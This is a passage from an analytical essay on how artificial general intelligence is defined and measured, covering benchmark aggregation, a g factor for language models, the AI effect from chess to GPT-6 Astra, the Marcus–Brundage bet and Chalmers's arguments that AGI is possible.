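Morris and colleagues proposed levels of AGI that compare machines with skilled adults. According to Aguilera Briones, "Competent" is the level closest to what most people had previously meant by AGI, and the chatbots of 2023 were one level lower, at "Emerging". Morris and colleagues explained how to grade a system once the tasks are chosen, but left the choice of tasks to later work. The same system could be competent at 60 per cent of the tasks on one list and 40 per cent of those on another.

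*A Definition of AGI*, by Dan Hendrycks and 32 co-authors (October 2025), defines AGI as AI that matches the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It scores systems on ten domains taken from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) classification of human abilities: general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, on-the-spot reasoning, working memory, storing long-term memories, retrieving them, vision, hearing and speed. Each domain is worth 10 per cent, and a system that scores 100 per cent counts as AGI.

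On this scale GPT-4 scored 27 per cent and GPT-5 a little under 60. Aguilera Briones describes the models' profile as "jagged", with strong results on tasks that rely most on knowledge and very weak ones in storing long-term memories, a gap that the total score can hide.

The equal weights do not come from psychology. The CHC scheme groups abilities that tend to go together in people, but it gives no reason to think that hearing is as important as reasoning. The weights also depend on how abilities are divided into domains. Memory makes up 30 per cent of the score because it counts as three of the ten domains. If it counted as one domain out of eight, it would make up 12.5 per cent.

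### Turning ten scores into one

Adding up the domains also means that strength in one can make up for weakness in another. A geometric mean allows much less of this. For ten domains, one multiplies the ten scores together and takes the tenth root, so a single zero makes the whole result zero. The table compares three imaginary systems:

| Scores in the ten domains | Ordinary average | Geometric mean | Lowest score |
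|---|---|---|---|
| Nine at 100%, one at 0% | 90% | 0% | 0% |
| Five at 100%, five at 30% | 65% | 55% | 30% |
| All at 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |

The ordinary average ranks the first system highest and the third lowest, while the other two methods reverse the order. If AGI required 80 per cent, the first system would qualify by one method and get the worst possible score by another. The three methods give the same score only when a system performs equally well in every domain. All three therefore give 100 per cent to a system that meets Hendrycks and colleagues' own standard, but their scores differ for any system with uneven results.

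The geometric mean gives zero to anything that scores zero in one domain. That seems reasonable for a machine that cannot store anything new, since it could hardly learn a job. But a deaf person who did perfectly in the other nine domains would also get zero, and nobody thinks that deaf people lack general intelligence. The geometric mean is also very sensitive near zero. Raising the first system's worst score from 0 to 1 per cent would raise its geometric mean from 0 to 63 per cent.

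The importance of memory to intelligence is harder to judge than that of hearing. After brain surgery in 1953, Henry Molaison could no longer form lasting memories of new facts and events, but he could still hold a conversation and his IQ was above average. Most people would call him intelligent, though he could not have learned an unfamiliar job in the usual way. To decide how much such a gap should count in a machine, we would have to know which other abilities depend on the missing one. An account of intelligence would help with this, and averaging scores across abilities cannot replace it.

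Burnell and colleagues avoid part of the problem by reporting a separate result for each of their ten faculties. This profile gives more information than a total score, but anyone who wants a yes-or-no answer still has to decide which profiles are good enough.

Two systems can have the same average success even if one fails only at the hardest tasks and the other fails at some trivial ones. To distinguish them, Dhar and colleagues plot a system's success against task difficulty, measure how widely the successes spread along the curve, and define generality as 1 divided by that spread. Suppose one system solves every task up to difficulty 10 and none harder, while another solves a random half of the tasks up to difficulty 20. The areas under their curves are equal, but the formula gives the first system a generality of 0.11 and the second 0.055.

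This matters because we can rely on the first system for any task below a certain difficulty. But the number alone would be misleading. A system that solved everything up to difficulty 1 and nothing harder would have a generality of about 3.5, far above either of the others, because its few successes are so close in difficulty. The measure is useful only for comparing systems of similar overall ability. It also requires a scale of difficulty that suits them all, but what is hard for people is often easy for machines.

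### A g factor for machines

Psychologists chose the CHC domains by studying how test scores correlate among people. Krakauer studied how scores correlate among AI systems, treating 39 language models released between 2019 and 2025 as the people and 14 benchmarks as the mental tests. He used principal component analysis, a relative of factor analysis, to find the weighted combination of scores that accounts for the most variation between models. He calls this combination G.

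Fewer than half of the models' scores on these benchmarks were available, so his main analysis covers the 19 models with complete results on five. These five benchmarks tested general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics, programming and graduate-level science. G accounted for 90 per cent of the differences in the models' scores, compared with 40 to 60 per cent in typical studies of people. Across a wider set of eight benchmarks, all 28 correlations were positive and averaged 0.82.

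Much of this arises because companies build each model to improve on the last, so early models are worse at everything than later ones. Krakauer therefore worked out each benchmark's trend over time and looked only at how far each model was above or below it. G still accounted for 77 per cent. In an earlier study of 591 models, Ilić and Gignac had found a general factor that accounted for about 66 per cent. They interpreted it as achievement, similar to crystallised ability in people, and found little evidence of fluid ability.

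Krakauer's *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* reports that G accounted for 92 per cent of the differences on the five benchmarks among seven models released between March 2023 and March 2024, and 77 per cent among seven released in the following six months. Krakauer thinks the share fell because companies, which had all been building bigger models with more data, began to specialise. This is plausible, but with only seven models in each group, the fall could be due to chance. Later models seem to differ in two ways, with some better at long chains of reasoning and others at recalling facts, but Krakauer had only four of these models and says he cannot confirm the second factor statistically.

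Krakauer also looked for specialisation by subtracting G's contribution from each score. Seven of the ten correlations between the remainders were negative, and he concludes that models gain one ability partly at the expense of another. Most of this negative correlation is probably a by-product of the method. Because G gives the five benchmarks almost equal weight, each model's five remainders must roughly cancel out, so a model that does better than expected on one benchmark must do worse than expected on others. With five benchmarks, this alone produces an average correlation of about −0.25, close to the −0.24 he found.

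Competition mathematics scores correlated with graduate-level science scores, and school arithmetic scores with programming scores. Hendrycks and colleagues put all mathematics in one domain, as a psychologist might, but these correlations suggest that machines' abilities may divide up differently. The evidence is weak, because the correlation between competition mathematics and science almost disappeared in the second group of seven models.

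The statistical methods used on people also work on machines, but the results need not mean the same thing. Language models learn from much of the same text, so they are less distinct from one another than human test-takers usually are, and their developers often know the benchmarks in advance. Shared text could produce positive correlations much as Thomson's shared bonds would. A strong G in machines, like a strong g in people, is not evidence of breadth.

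Psychologists call the degree to which a test measures what it is meant to measure its construct validity. IQ scores predict how people do at school and work, which supports the tests' validity for people but not for machines. Researchers could test their validity for machines by checking whether models with higher scores learn unfamiliar jobs faster.

### General at which tasks?

Majumdar thinks that calling a system AGI is not a definite claim unless the tasks are named. He says the claim must specify a family of tasks, how often each comes up, how to score performance, and how much time, computing power and other resources the system may use. He then lists nine requirements. One is breadth, meaning that the system must reach a set standard on nearly all tasks drawn from the family. Others include adapting to a new task after limited practice, combining skills, and identifying when it is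 likely to fail.

He proves that a system can be AGI for one mix of tasks and not for another. If a system does one task well and another badly, it is AGI for a mix consisting entirely of the first task but not for a mix consisting entirely of the second. Nobody would propose either mix as a test of general intelligence, but the point also holds for more sensible mixes. Whether a machine counts as AGI could depend on whether the mix is based on office work or on raising children.

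Majumdar also claims that arbitrarily small changes to the mix of tasks can destroy a system's status as AGI, but this is an exaggeration. Suppose the definition allows failure on 5 per cent of tasks and the system fails on 2 per cent. Disqualifying it would require replacing slightly more than 3 per cent of the mix with tasks it fails. Only a system already at the limit would lose its status after a tiny change, just as a student who passes an exam by one mark could fail after a tiny change to the questions.

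Majumdar's strongest-sounding result is that no computer program can correctly certify which systems are AGI. He relies on Rice's theorem of 1953, which says that no program can always tell correctly from another program's code whether that program has a given property of behaviour, unless all programs have the property or none do. But the theorem concerns programs that may run for ever, and Majumdar's systems must keep to a fixed budget. If the list of tasks were finite, a certifier could in principle run each system on every task and count the failures.

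Even if the result were correct, it would not support step 3 of the argument, that we could not recognise AGI. By Rice's theorem, no program can determine, for every possible program, whether it adds correctly, yet engineers have excellent reason to believe that particular calculators do. Recognising AGI likewise requires only good reason to believe that a particular system has it. If examiners drew 100 tasks at random from an agreed list and the system succeeded at all of them, they would have good reason to think that it would fail at fewer than 6 per cent of the tasks on the list. A system with a failure rate of 6 per cent would pass all 100 only about once in 500 attempts.

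Majumdar's demand to name the tasks is still fair, and people can meet it. The usual definition of AGI partly meets it by referring to the cognitive tasks people can do, though it does not say which tasks matter most or how many a machine may fail. Majumdar also concludes that a predicted date for AGI has no formal meaning until someone names the tasks. This gives some support to the requirement in step 4 that a forecaster know what would count as success, but she can meet that requirement by choosing a list of tasks before forecasting.

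Aguilera Briones shows how much the choice of definition can matter. He considers the claim that current systems are AGI because they do better than a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. Using evidence from 2024 and 2025, he finds that the claim holds only under a definition based on task performance. It fails under the levels of AGI, the CHC-based definition and Chollet's definition, which he writes are "three quantities" rather than three estimates of one quantity. He thinks an economic definition would need evidence that machines were replacing workers. He did all the scoring himself, and newer systems might do better, so the disagreement between definitions matters more than the individual verdicts.

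Researchers can often agree that one model is more capable than another without agreeing on how capable a model must be to count as AGI. Krakauer's correlations show that benchmarks of quite different subjects rank language models in roughly the same order, just as the thermometers that Regnault compared gave different numbers but put things in the same order. But researchers have no equivalent of the boiling point to use as a fixed mark for AGI.

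### No accepted test

An operational test is a procedure whose result people agree in advance will count for or against a claim. On 10 September 2026, after two technology executives suggested that AGI was already here, the AGI Society published a comparison of GPT-6 Astra's results with the tests researchers have proposed. The society found "no generally accepted empirical test for AGI".

Many tests have been proposed, some of them very practical. The Wozniak Coffee Test, named after Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, requires a robot to go into an unfamiliar house and make a cup of coffee. In the Robot Student Test, a machine would take a university degree. The computer scientist Nils Nilsson suggested testing whether machines could do the jobs that people are paid to do. The Lovelace Test requires a machine to create something that its designers cannot explain from the way they built it.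 That would be an odd condition for intelligence, because a machine could fail simply because its designers understood it well.

These tests may not agree. A robot might make coffee in any kitchen but fail every university exam, and a language model might earn a degree without having the body it would need to make coffee. The Coffee Test also includes physical work, which most definitions of AGI leave out.

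Astra's results were uneven. OpenAI reported 97.6 per cent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of advanced mathematics problems, but 72.6 per cent on OSWorld 2.0, which tests how well a system uses a computer, and 41.4 per cent on AutomationBench. The AGI Society points out that nobody had tested Astra directly on some other abilities that researchers consider part of general intelligence. The society could cite only the results of earlier GPT models for Turing's game.

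It also warns against combining the achievements of different systems. Even if a company's machines could together do everything, that would not show that any one of them was general. Within days of the executives' remarks, OpenAI announced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, an open question about the equations of fluid flow. An internal model more capable than Astra had produced the proof, and Astra had only helped to formalise and check it. Even if the proof is correct, finding it would not count as Astra's achievement.

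Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of the AI industry, and the policy researcher Miles Brundage proposed the closest thing to an operational test in the comparison. They named ten very different tasks and said that success at eight or more would be strong evidence of generality. They could agree on that number without a theory of intelligence. But their agreement does not show that the test measures generality, which depends on whether a machine that passed could also do most of the things they left off the list.

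## Why the standard for machine intelligence keeps moving

Before Marcus and Brundage named tasks that should be beyond any machine without general intelligence, others had said the same of chess, Go and conversation. Each time a machine succeeded, most commentators decided that the task had not required general intelligence after all, a tendency known as the AI effect. If people do this whatever a machine achieves, no result could persuade them that AGI exists, but if they have a good reason each time, they are learning something about intelligence.

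### Early descriptions of the AI effect

The mathematician Claude Shannon foresaw the problem in 1950, in one of the first papers on computer chess. He wrote that people generally thought skilful chess required thinking, so a good chess program would force us either to admit that machines could think or "to further restrict our concept of 'thinking'".

Pamela McCorduck interviewed many of the founders of artificial intelligence for her history *Machines Who Think* (1979) and found that people had mostly narrowed what they counted as thinking. Whenever someone got a computer to do something new, such as play good checkers, "there was a chorus of critics to say, 'that's not thinking'".

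In the same year, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter published *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, which included what he called Tesler's Theorem: "AI is whatever hasn't been done yet." He got it from the computer scientist Larry Tesler, who later said his actual words were "Intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet."

Hofstadter's version is about the name of a research field, while Tesler's is about intelligence itself. A phone's route planner fits Hofstadter's version. It uses search methods that AI researchers helped to develop in the 1960s, and hardly anyone now calls it AI, but people may still believe that planning a route takes intelligence. Tesler explained that many people define humanity partly by its supposedly unique intelligence, so they conclude that whatever a machine or an animal can do must be something other than intelligence.

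Alan Turing had given a different explanation in "Intelligent Machinery", a report he wrote in 1948 for Britain's National Physical Laboratory. He thought that whether we regard something as intelligent depends as much on "our own state of mind and training" as on the thing itself. If we can explain and predict its behaviour, we are less inclined to see it as intelligent. Two people could therefore disagree about whether a machine is intelligent because one had found out its rules. Turing had tried something like this with chess. One person worked out moves by following written instructions, and a weak player could find it hard to tell whether he was playing against the instructions or another weak player.

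Tesler's explanation is about people protecting their pride, and Turing's is about understanding. If Tesler is right, we should expect people to dismiss a successful machine even when nobody knows how it works, whereas if Turing is right, we should expect them to keep calling it intelligent until somebody explains it.

### Chess

In a 1958 paper, Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that a computer would be the world chess champion within ten years, unless the rules barred it from competing. In another paper that year, they and Cliff Shaw wrote that anyone who built a successful chess machine "would seem to have penetrated to the core of human intellectual endeavor". They considered that some trick might produce excellent chess without teaching us anything about human thought, just as the wheel gets us around very well without working like a leg, but they saw no sign of one.

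Hofstadter was more definite. In 1979 he speculated that no program that only played chess would ever beat everyone. He thought a program that could beat everyone would have general intelligence, and might decline a game, saying it was bored with chess and would rather talk about poetry. In his view, real intelligence depended on being able to step outside whatever system one was working in.

IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in May 1997 by 3½ games to 2½. It examined up to 200 million positions a second on custom chips and scored them with a formula its engineers had tuned with grandmasters' help. It could not discuss poetry or even play checkers. Deep Blue fulfilled Simon and Newell's prediction about thirty years late, using the sort of trick they had looked for and not found.

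Kasparov's opinion changed much as Turing would have expected. After losing a game to an earlier version of Deep Blue in February 1996, he wrote in *Time* that he had sensed a new kind of intelligence across the table. The machine had given up a pawn for what looked like a long-term advantage, as a strong human player might. He later learned that it had simply calculated far enough ahead to find that it would win the pawn back. He wondered whether a move he would have made himself was still intelligent if the machine had made it for a completely different reason. In his 2017 book *Deep Thinking*, he wrote that Deep Blue was intelligent only in the way a programmable alarm clock is.

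Hofstadter also changed his mind. "I used to think chess required thought," he told the New York Times after the 1996 match. "Now, I realize it doesn't." He didn't think this made Kasparov a shallow thinker. He concluded that a machine could play chess without deep thought, just as it is possible to fly without flapping one's wings. The next year Drew McDermott, who had mocked his colleagues for labelling part of a program "UNDERSTAND", wrote that denying Deep Blue really thought about chess was like denying that an aeroplane really flies because it doesn't flap its wings. The two men agreed about how Deep Blue worked, but Hofstadter compared flapping to thinking itself, and McDermott compared it only to the human way of thinking.

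People could still disagree about the word "thinking", but Deep Blue disproved Hofstadter's 1979 claim that only a general intelligence could beat everyone at chess. Deep Blue played that well, and it plainly wasn't a general intelligence.

### Go and conversation

Two months after Deep Blue's victory, a New York Times article proposed the board game Go as a better test. It said that a computer beating a Go champion would be a sign that AI was becoming "as good as the real thing". The astrophysicist Piet Hut told the newspaper that such a win might take a hundred years.

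Go has about 250 possible moves at a typical turn, compared with about 35 in chess. Looking four moves ahead means considering about 1.5 million sequences in chess (35⁴) and 3.9 billion in Go (250⁴), so Deep Blue's method would not have worked for Go. Google DeepMind's AlphaGo learned which moves were worth considering, first from human games and then by playing against itself. In 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, four games to one.

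Go turned out not to require general intelligence either. AlphaGo could only play Go, and later programs had weaknesses that no strong human player would have. In 2023 the amateur Kellin Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against KataGo, a program much stronger than any person, by slowly encircling a group of its stones. He had learned the tactic from researchers who trained another program to look for such weaknesses.

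Success at conversation is harder to dismiss. Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* says that when GPT-4.5 passed a Turing test in 2025, the result "barely made the news". Critics can point out that the test mostly consisted of five minutes of small talk. But they can't call the model narrow, as they could with chess and Go programs, because a language model that chats well can usually also write code, summarise contracts and explain photosynthesis.

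Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, thinks this is no coincidence. He told Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, that language is an "AGI-complete" task, meaning that a machine that masters it gains a much wider range of abilities. A person with brain damage may lose the ability to speak or understand words and still do mathematics or play chess, but Agüera y Arcas says that language models have no such clean division between language and reasoning. If he is right, conversation is better evidence than chess of a machine's breadth, although a machine with broad abilities could still do many things badly.

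### Bias, discovery or different standards

The AI effect might simply be a bias in favour of humans. According to Scientific American, Hofstadter has argued that we dismiss an ability as merely mechanical to keep humanity distinct. Some experimental evidence supports this. Erik Santoro and Benoît Monin reported in 2023 that people who had just read about advances in AI rated distinctively human attributes as more essential to being human. People have treated animals similarly. After Jane Goodall saw chimpanzees making tools in 1960, her mentor Louis Leakey said that we must now redefine "tool", redefine "man", or accept chimpanzees as humans.

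People are often biased in favour of machines too. Weizenbaum's secretary wanted privacy for her conversation with ELIZA, and researchers call the tendency to read human qualities into simple programs the ELIZA effect. R&D World quotes Gary Marcus's claim that language models are "preying on" it. A biased person can also be right. Someone who dismissed Deep Blue out of wounded pride was still correct that it lacked general intelligence.

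Before 1997, many people thought that a machine without general intelligence was very unlikely to play championship chess. Deep Blue showed that one could, so chess lost nearly all its value as evidence of general intelligence in machines. That discovery is enough to explain why Hofstadter changed his mind about chess. We don't need to assume he was biased, since anyone who had held his earlier view should have done the same.

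The standard can also seem to move when nobody has moved it. Suppose that in 1990 five critics each name one task that would convince them, and never change their choice: chess, Go, conversation, a law exam and running a company. In 1997 the first critic is satisfied, so a reporter who wants a sceptical quote has to call one of the others. By 2026 perhaps only the last is still unconvinced. Newspaper readers would think that "the critics" had raised their standard from chess to running a company.

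Some of the present disagreement about AGI is between people who apply different standards, and none of them needs to have changed his mind. Agüera y Arcas and the computer scientist Peter Norvig announced in 2023 that AGI had arrived, because language models could do things they hadn't been directly trained to do. Joscha Bach, who was also in the field early, told Musser that a truly intelligent system should be far more compact than we are and should learn better from much less reading. Ben Goertzel, who helped to popularise the term AGI, uses Astra and says it lacks a creative spark and only does things he could do himself, but faster.

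Even the term's history doesn't support any one side. Mark Gubrud's 1997 definition covered systems that could be used in essentially any industrial or military operation that would otherwise need human intelligence. In March 2026, Zvi noted in *AI #161 Part 1* that the first person to use the term now says we have AGI.

We have to follow individuals over time to find out whether anyone has changed their standard. Hofstadter changed his and said so. McCarthy did not change his. He was still willing to accept the Turing test in 2007, and he had complained that chess programs substituted computation for understanding. All three explanations are probably true of somebody, but discovery best explains what well-informed people concluded about chess and Go, and different standards explain more of the argument about language models.

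### Telling revision from evasion

The philosopher of science Imre Lakatos thought that scientists could reasonably revise a theory to protect it from contrary evidence if the revision predicted something new and at least some of its predictions came true. In the 1840s, Uranus was not moving as Newton's theory predicted. The astronomer Urbain Le Verrier saved the theory by proposing an unseen planet and calculating where it must be, and observers in Berlin found Neptune within a degree of that position. If he had said only that some undetectable influence was pulling Uranus off course, he would have explained the same observations without predicting anything new, and Lakatos would have called the change ad hoc.

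After Deep Blue's victory, a critic might say that chess never required general intelligence. This implies that faster versions of the same program will keep winning at chess without learning to converse or run a shop, a prediction that could have failed but didn't. Another critic might respond to every success by saying that it isn't real intelligence, without ever naming an achievement that would be. Nothing a machine did could prove him wrong, so we learn nothing about machines from his verdict.

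A critic might say that Go requires general intelligence, then that conversation does, then that a mathematics olympiad does, and admit each time that she was wrong. These revisions are honest, but after several such mistakes, both she and we should be much less confident that she can tell which tasks require general intelligence.

One safeguard is to fix the test in advance. Marcus and Brundage did this on 30 December 2024, when they bet on whether AI systems would be able to do at least eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027. They took the tasks from essays Marcus wrote in 2023 and 2024, leaving out any that involved physical action.

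| Level | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Ordinary adults | Follow a new film and explain its plot and characters; do the same for a new novel; write accurate, engaging short biographies and obituaries; learn the basics of almost any new video game within hours |
| Experts | Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases; write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from an ordinary description |
| The most proficient people | Write Pulitzer-standard books; write Oscar-standard screenplays; make Nobel-standard scientific discoveries; convert published mathematical proofs into a form that software can check |

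They also settled details that people might otherwise dispute later. Ten completely separate systems do not count, though some tailoring to each task is allowed. The costs must be modest, for example a million dollars of computing and ten weeks of one person's work for each task. A panel of judges acceptable to both men will decide.

If the machines fall short, Brundage will give $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice, and if they succeed, Marcus will give $2,000 to one of Brundage's. Someone who cared only about the money would take Brundage's side only if they thought it had more than about a 91 per cent chance of winning. In January 2025, the 54 forecasters on the Metaculus question *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Brundage a 17 per cent chance.

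Marcus and Brundage later made one of the tasks easier. After the mathematician Daniel Litt raised concerns about the proof task, they limited it to papers that build on mathematics already available in a checkable form, and defined success as 20 correct conversions out of 20. This changed the standard, but they did it openly and before anyone knew the result.

In a September 2026 post reproduced in the forum thread *On Progress Toward AGI*, Marcus wrote that, as far as he knew, no AI had succeeded at any of the ten tasks. Before Astra's release, he had said in *OpenAI’s amazing — but vastly oversold — new model Astra* that he would be surprised if it managed even five. Marcus is one of the bettors, so he is not neutral, and the judges might be more generous. Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 suggest that it may be close to succeeding at the video game task, though the ARC-AGI-3 puzzles are much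 smaller than most commercial games.

Fixing the tasks also doesn't remove the need for judgement. The blog post *hurtling through 2026* checks progress on another list of predictions, each with an easier and a harder version. One prediction is about making a game from a one-paragraph prompt. The AI models that the blogger consulted rated the easier version as probably fulfilled, citing games whose makers advertised them as almost entirely AI-made. The blogger suspected that most of those games had involved more human help than the rules allowed.

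The bet sets a much higher threshold than the usual meaning of AGI. It requires eight tasks, which hardly any human could do, and even a system that did all six of the easier ones would need two of the four hardest. Failure would therefore be only weak evidence against generality, unless the machine could not follow films and novels, which we expect of ordinary adults.

### The claims of September 2026

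Musser observes that AI researchers used to redraw the boundary between machines and people to keep the two apart, but the leading companies are now trying to remove it. At the launch of GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that people might one day date the arrival of AGI to this model. Fried (2026) reports in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* that Brockman said he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI, but left users to decide whether Astra met the definition.

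Brockman gave reasons but no standard. Formosa Deportiva's *OpenAI hails new era of artificial general intelligence with Astra model release* quotes him as saying that such models are solving mathematical problems that had been open for a century, and that people can use them to speed up the economy and help in their own lives. The last two reasons would apply equally to the personal computer. Goldstuck's *AI is now superior to humans* reports that when reporters pressed Brockman, he called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept".

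Brockman had been more specific earlier in 2026, when he told an interviewer that he was "70 to 80% there" on AGI and that within a couple of years AI would be able to do almost any intellectual task people do on a computer, according to R&D World. Astra does not meet that standard. It failed more than a quarter of the computer tasks in OSWorld 2.0, and Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* reports that it scored 59.3 per cent on a set of realistic office tasks. OpenAI did not formally claim AGI in its launch materials, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, had said days earlier that AGI was "a very poorly defined term" at best.

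Jensen Huang, chief executive of Nvidia, whose chips OpenAI used to train Astra, has announced AGI twice. In March 2026 the podcaster Lex Fridman asked him when an AI system would be able to start, grow and run a technology company worth more than a billion dollars. Jacobs (2026) reports in *"We've achieved AGI," says Nvidia CEO, but his own examples suggest otherwise* that Huang answered, "I think it's now." Huang added that Fridman had not said the company must last, and said the chance of 100,000 such systems building Nvidia was zero. In a September post, which The Tribune's *Nvidia Chief Jensen Huang declares arrival of AGI* reproduces, he congratulated OpenAI and mentioned the number of Nvidia processors involved. He gave no standard for AGI, so it is unclear what he thought had arrived that he had not already claimed in March.

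Within hours Marcus replied that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions", and called the post an attempt at "a takeover of a scientific question by corporate fiat". Earlier, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus had argued in *Rumors of AGI’s arrival have been greatly exaggerated* that people who make such claims confuse high benchmark scores with real-world flexibility, which used to be central to the meaning of AGI.

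The consultancy Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* quotes this exchange and argues that Marcus is the one moving the goalposts. It says he co-authored the October 2025 definition, which compares machines with a well-educated adult, and then shifted the debate to his ten tasks, some of which look more like superintelligence. But Marcus and Brundage agreed on the ten tasks ten months before that definition appeared, so Marcus did not invent them to exclude Astra. Forrester is right that the two standards differ greatly, because a well-educated adult would meet the definition but could not do enough of the tasks to win the bet.

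Forrester concludes that AGI is here because Astra meets criteria that the firm published in August 2025. Forrester deserves credit for setting the criteria in advance, but that doesn't ensure that they have much to do with general intelligence. Its first stage of AGI requires a system to work effectively only "within a specific domain under close supervision", which good tax software might come close to doing.

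### A definition worth money

The definition of AGI also used to affect what OpenAI owed Microsoft. According to Scientific American, under an agreement of 28 October 2025, Microsoft kept its special access to OpenAI's technology until OpenAI declared AGI, and an independent panel of experts would have to verify the declaration. The magazine does not say how the panel would have decided.

techtrenches.dev's *OpenAI Changed the AGI Deal. Then Declared the Era* (2026) cites reports that the companies' earlier agreement, from 2023, tied AGI to systems that could generate at least $100 billion in profit. Accountants could apply this test without defining intelligence, but profit does not measure intelligence. Google's parent company, Alphabet, made about $100 billion in profit in 2024, mostly from advertising, while a machine with general intelligence would earn nothing if its makers gave it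 away.

In April 2026 the companies changed the agreement again, so that OpenAI's payments run until 2030 whatever its technology achieves. Brockman said in September that there was "no contractual AGI triggering anymore". The newsletter points out that 129 days passed between the new agreement and his welcome to the AGI era. Under the October 2025 agreement, a formal declaration of AGI would have had large financial consequences and experts would have had to verify it. Brockman's remark had no such consequences and nobody had to check it, though the timing doesn't show that OpenAI changed the contract in order to make the claim.

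Geoffrey Irving, the chief scientist of the UK's AI Security Institute, has compared working towards AGI to a long drive to the San Francisco Bay Area. The edges of the Bay Area are vague, but this matters only to a driver who has nearly arrived. A driver leaving Chicago has more than 2,000 miles to go, so whether the Bay Area begins at Vacaville or at Vallejo, some 25 miles further on, changes the journey by about 1 per cent. On this view, it was reasonable to work towards AGI for decades without defining it, and people are arguing about the definition now because machines have become good enough for it to matter.

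The comparison works only if the different definitions are close together. Vacaville and Vallejo are on the same road, but a system could meet Agüera y Arcas's standard years before Bach's, or get steadily closer to one and no closer to the other. Some of the people arguing about whether artificial general intelligence has been achieved may mean different things by it.

### What people did not know about chess

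In 1979, Hofstadter thought that the best chess player must be able to discuss poetry. He presumably would not have thought this if psychologists had had a complete account of intelligence, so his mistake, and similar ones about Go, are some evidence for step 1 of the argument, that we lack such an account. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because people were also ignorant about machines.

Psychologists already knew a good deal about how people play chess. In 1973 William Chase and Herbert Simon reported that a master who saw a position from a real game for five seconds could remember it far better than a beginner could, but did little or no better when the pieces were placed at random. Masters had evidently learned to recognise thousands of familiar patterns. This was an advance in explaining human chess, but nobody could tell from it whether a machine might win in some other way.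 That depended on how well a very fast search would play, which people found out by building one.

So even a complete explanation of human intelligence might not have prevented the mistake. The explanation would have to be general enough for us to work out from it what any system needs to do a task, including a system that works nothing like a brain.

The history gives less support to step 3, the claim that we could not recognise AGI. Hardly anyone who understood Deep Blue or AlphaGo mistook either for a general intelligence, because each could obviously do only one thing. Astra is harder to rule out, because it can attempt nearly any task that a person does on a computer and succeeds at many of them.

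## Arguments that general AI is possible or impossible

The quickest way to prove that a machine can have general intelligence would be to point to one that has it. Chen and colleagues think today's language models already do. Anyone who rejects their standard for general intelligence needs another way to decide whether AGI is possible, a question philosophers and mathematicians have debated for more than sixty years.

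"Impossible" has several meanings in these arguments. Alchemists spent centuries trying to turn lead into gold by heating it and mixing it with other substances. They failed because chemical reactions cannot change one element into another. But the laws of physics allow the change, and in 1980 a group at Berkeley that included the chemist Glenn Seaborg used a particle accelerator to make a minute quantity of gold from bismuth, lead's neighbour in the periodic table. Making commercial quantities this way would still be far too expensive. Turning other metals into gold was therefore impossible by the alchemists' methods and remains infeasible in practice, but it is possible in principle. A perpetual motion machine is impossible even in principle, because the laws of thermodynamics rule it out whatever the method.

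### Copying a brain

The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, gives two arguments that there will be artificial intelligence at least equal to an average person's. One concerns emulating the brain, which means simulating its internal processes closely enough to reproduce its approximate patterns of behaviour:

1. The human brain is a machine.
2. Before long, we will have the capacity to emulate this machine.
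3. If we emulate it, there will be human-level AI.
4. So, unless something prevents it, there will be human-level AI before long.

"Before long" means within centuries. The things that might prevent it include a nuclear war, a ban and a simple lack of interest.

Chalmers defines a machine as any complex system whose parts behave and interact according to laws. He says that the brain, like every other organ of the body, appears to be one. Someone could deny this by holding that a non-physical mind intervenes in what the brain does. Chalmers has some sympathy for the view that consciousness is not physical, but he sees little evidence that it affects behaviour in ways that cannot be emulated. He adds that we know too little about the brain and consciousness to consider the matter entirely settled.

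To support premise 2, Chalmers argues that a computer could in principle simulate the brain's smallest physical processes as closely as anyone likes. The words "before long" need further support, since such a simulation might take an absurd amount of computing power. For that, he relies on scientists' steady progress in simulating biological systems. Their crude model of a fly's feeding behaviour is still very far from a simulation of a person, so premise 2 is much better supported as a claim about what is possible in principle than as a prediction for the next few centuries.

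John Searle and Ned Block would reject premise 3, because they think an emulation could behave exactly like a person without having a mind or intelligence. Chalmers sets this objection aside by measuring intelligence only by behaviour. Behaviour is enough for AGI as usually defined, since a machine that could do most of the cognitive tasks people do would qualify whether or not it understood anything.

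Emulating a brain would not require an explanation of intelligence, because someone could copy a brain without finding out how it works, as they could copy the chip that Jonas and Kording studied. They would need to know only which details of the neurons and their connections to reproduce and which they could ignore.

### What evolution achieved

Chalmers's other argument is shorter:

1. Evolution produced human-level intelligence, mechanically and without miracles.
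2. If evolution did this, we can produce human-level AI before long.
3. So, unless something prevents it, there will be human-level AI before long.

Evolution produced human intelligence without any intelligence or foresight. Chalmers reasons that people, who have both, should in principle be able to produce intelligence much faster. He accepts that a critic could say evolution needed an enormously complicated history or enormous luck.

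Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, say that the evolutionary argument depends on an unstated premise, that human intelligence was not extremely hard for evolution to produce. We can't infer this from the fact that intelligence evolved here, because we may have been lucky. Even if intelligence evolved on only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ planets with life, the intelligent beings on that planet would still find that evolution had produced them.

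This objection concerns how hard it was for general intelligence to arise, and therefore whether engineers should expect to build it. It does not affect whether AGI is possible in principle, because however lucky Earth was, matter obeying ordinary physical laws has produced general intelligence at least once.

Shulman and Bostrom's replies to the objection depend on how people should reason about their own existence, which philosophers have not settled. In their example, God creates ten people in rooms numbered 1 to 10 if a coin lands heads, and a thousand people in rooms 1 to 1,000 if it lands tails. You know this, and you find that you are in room 7.

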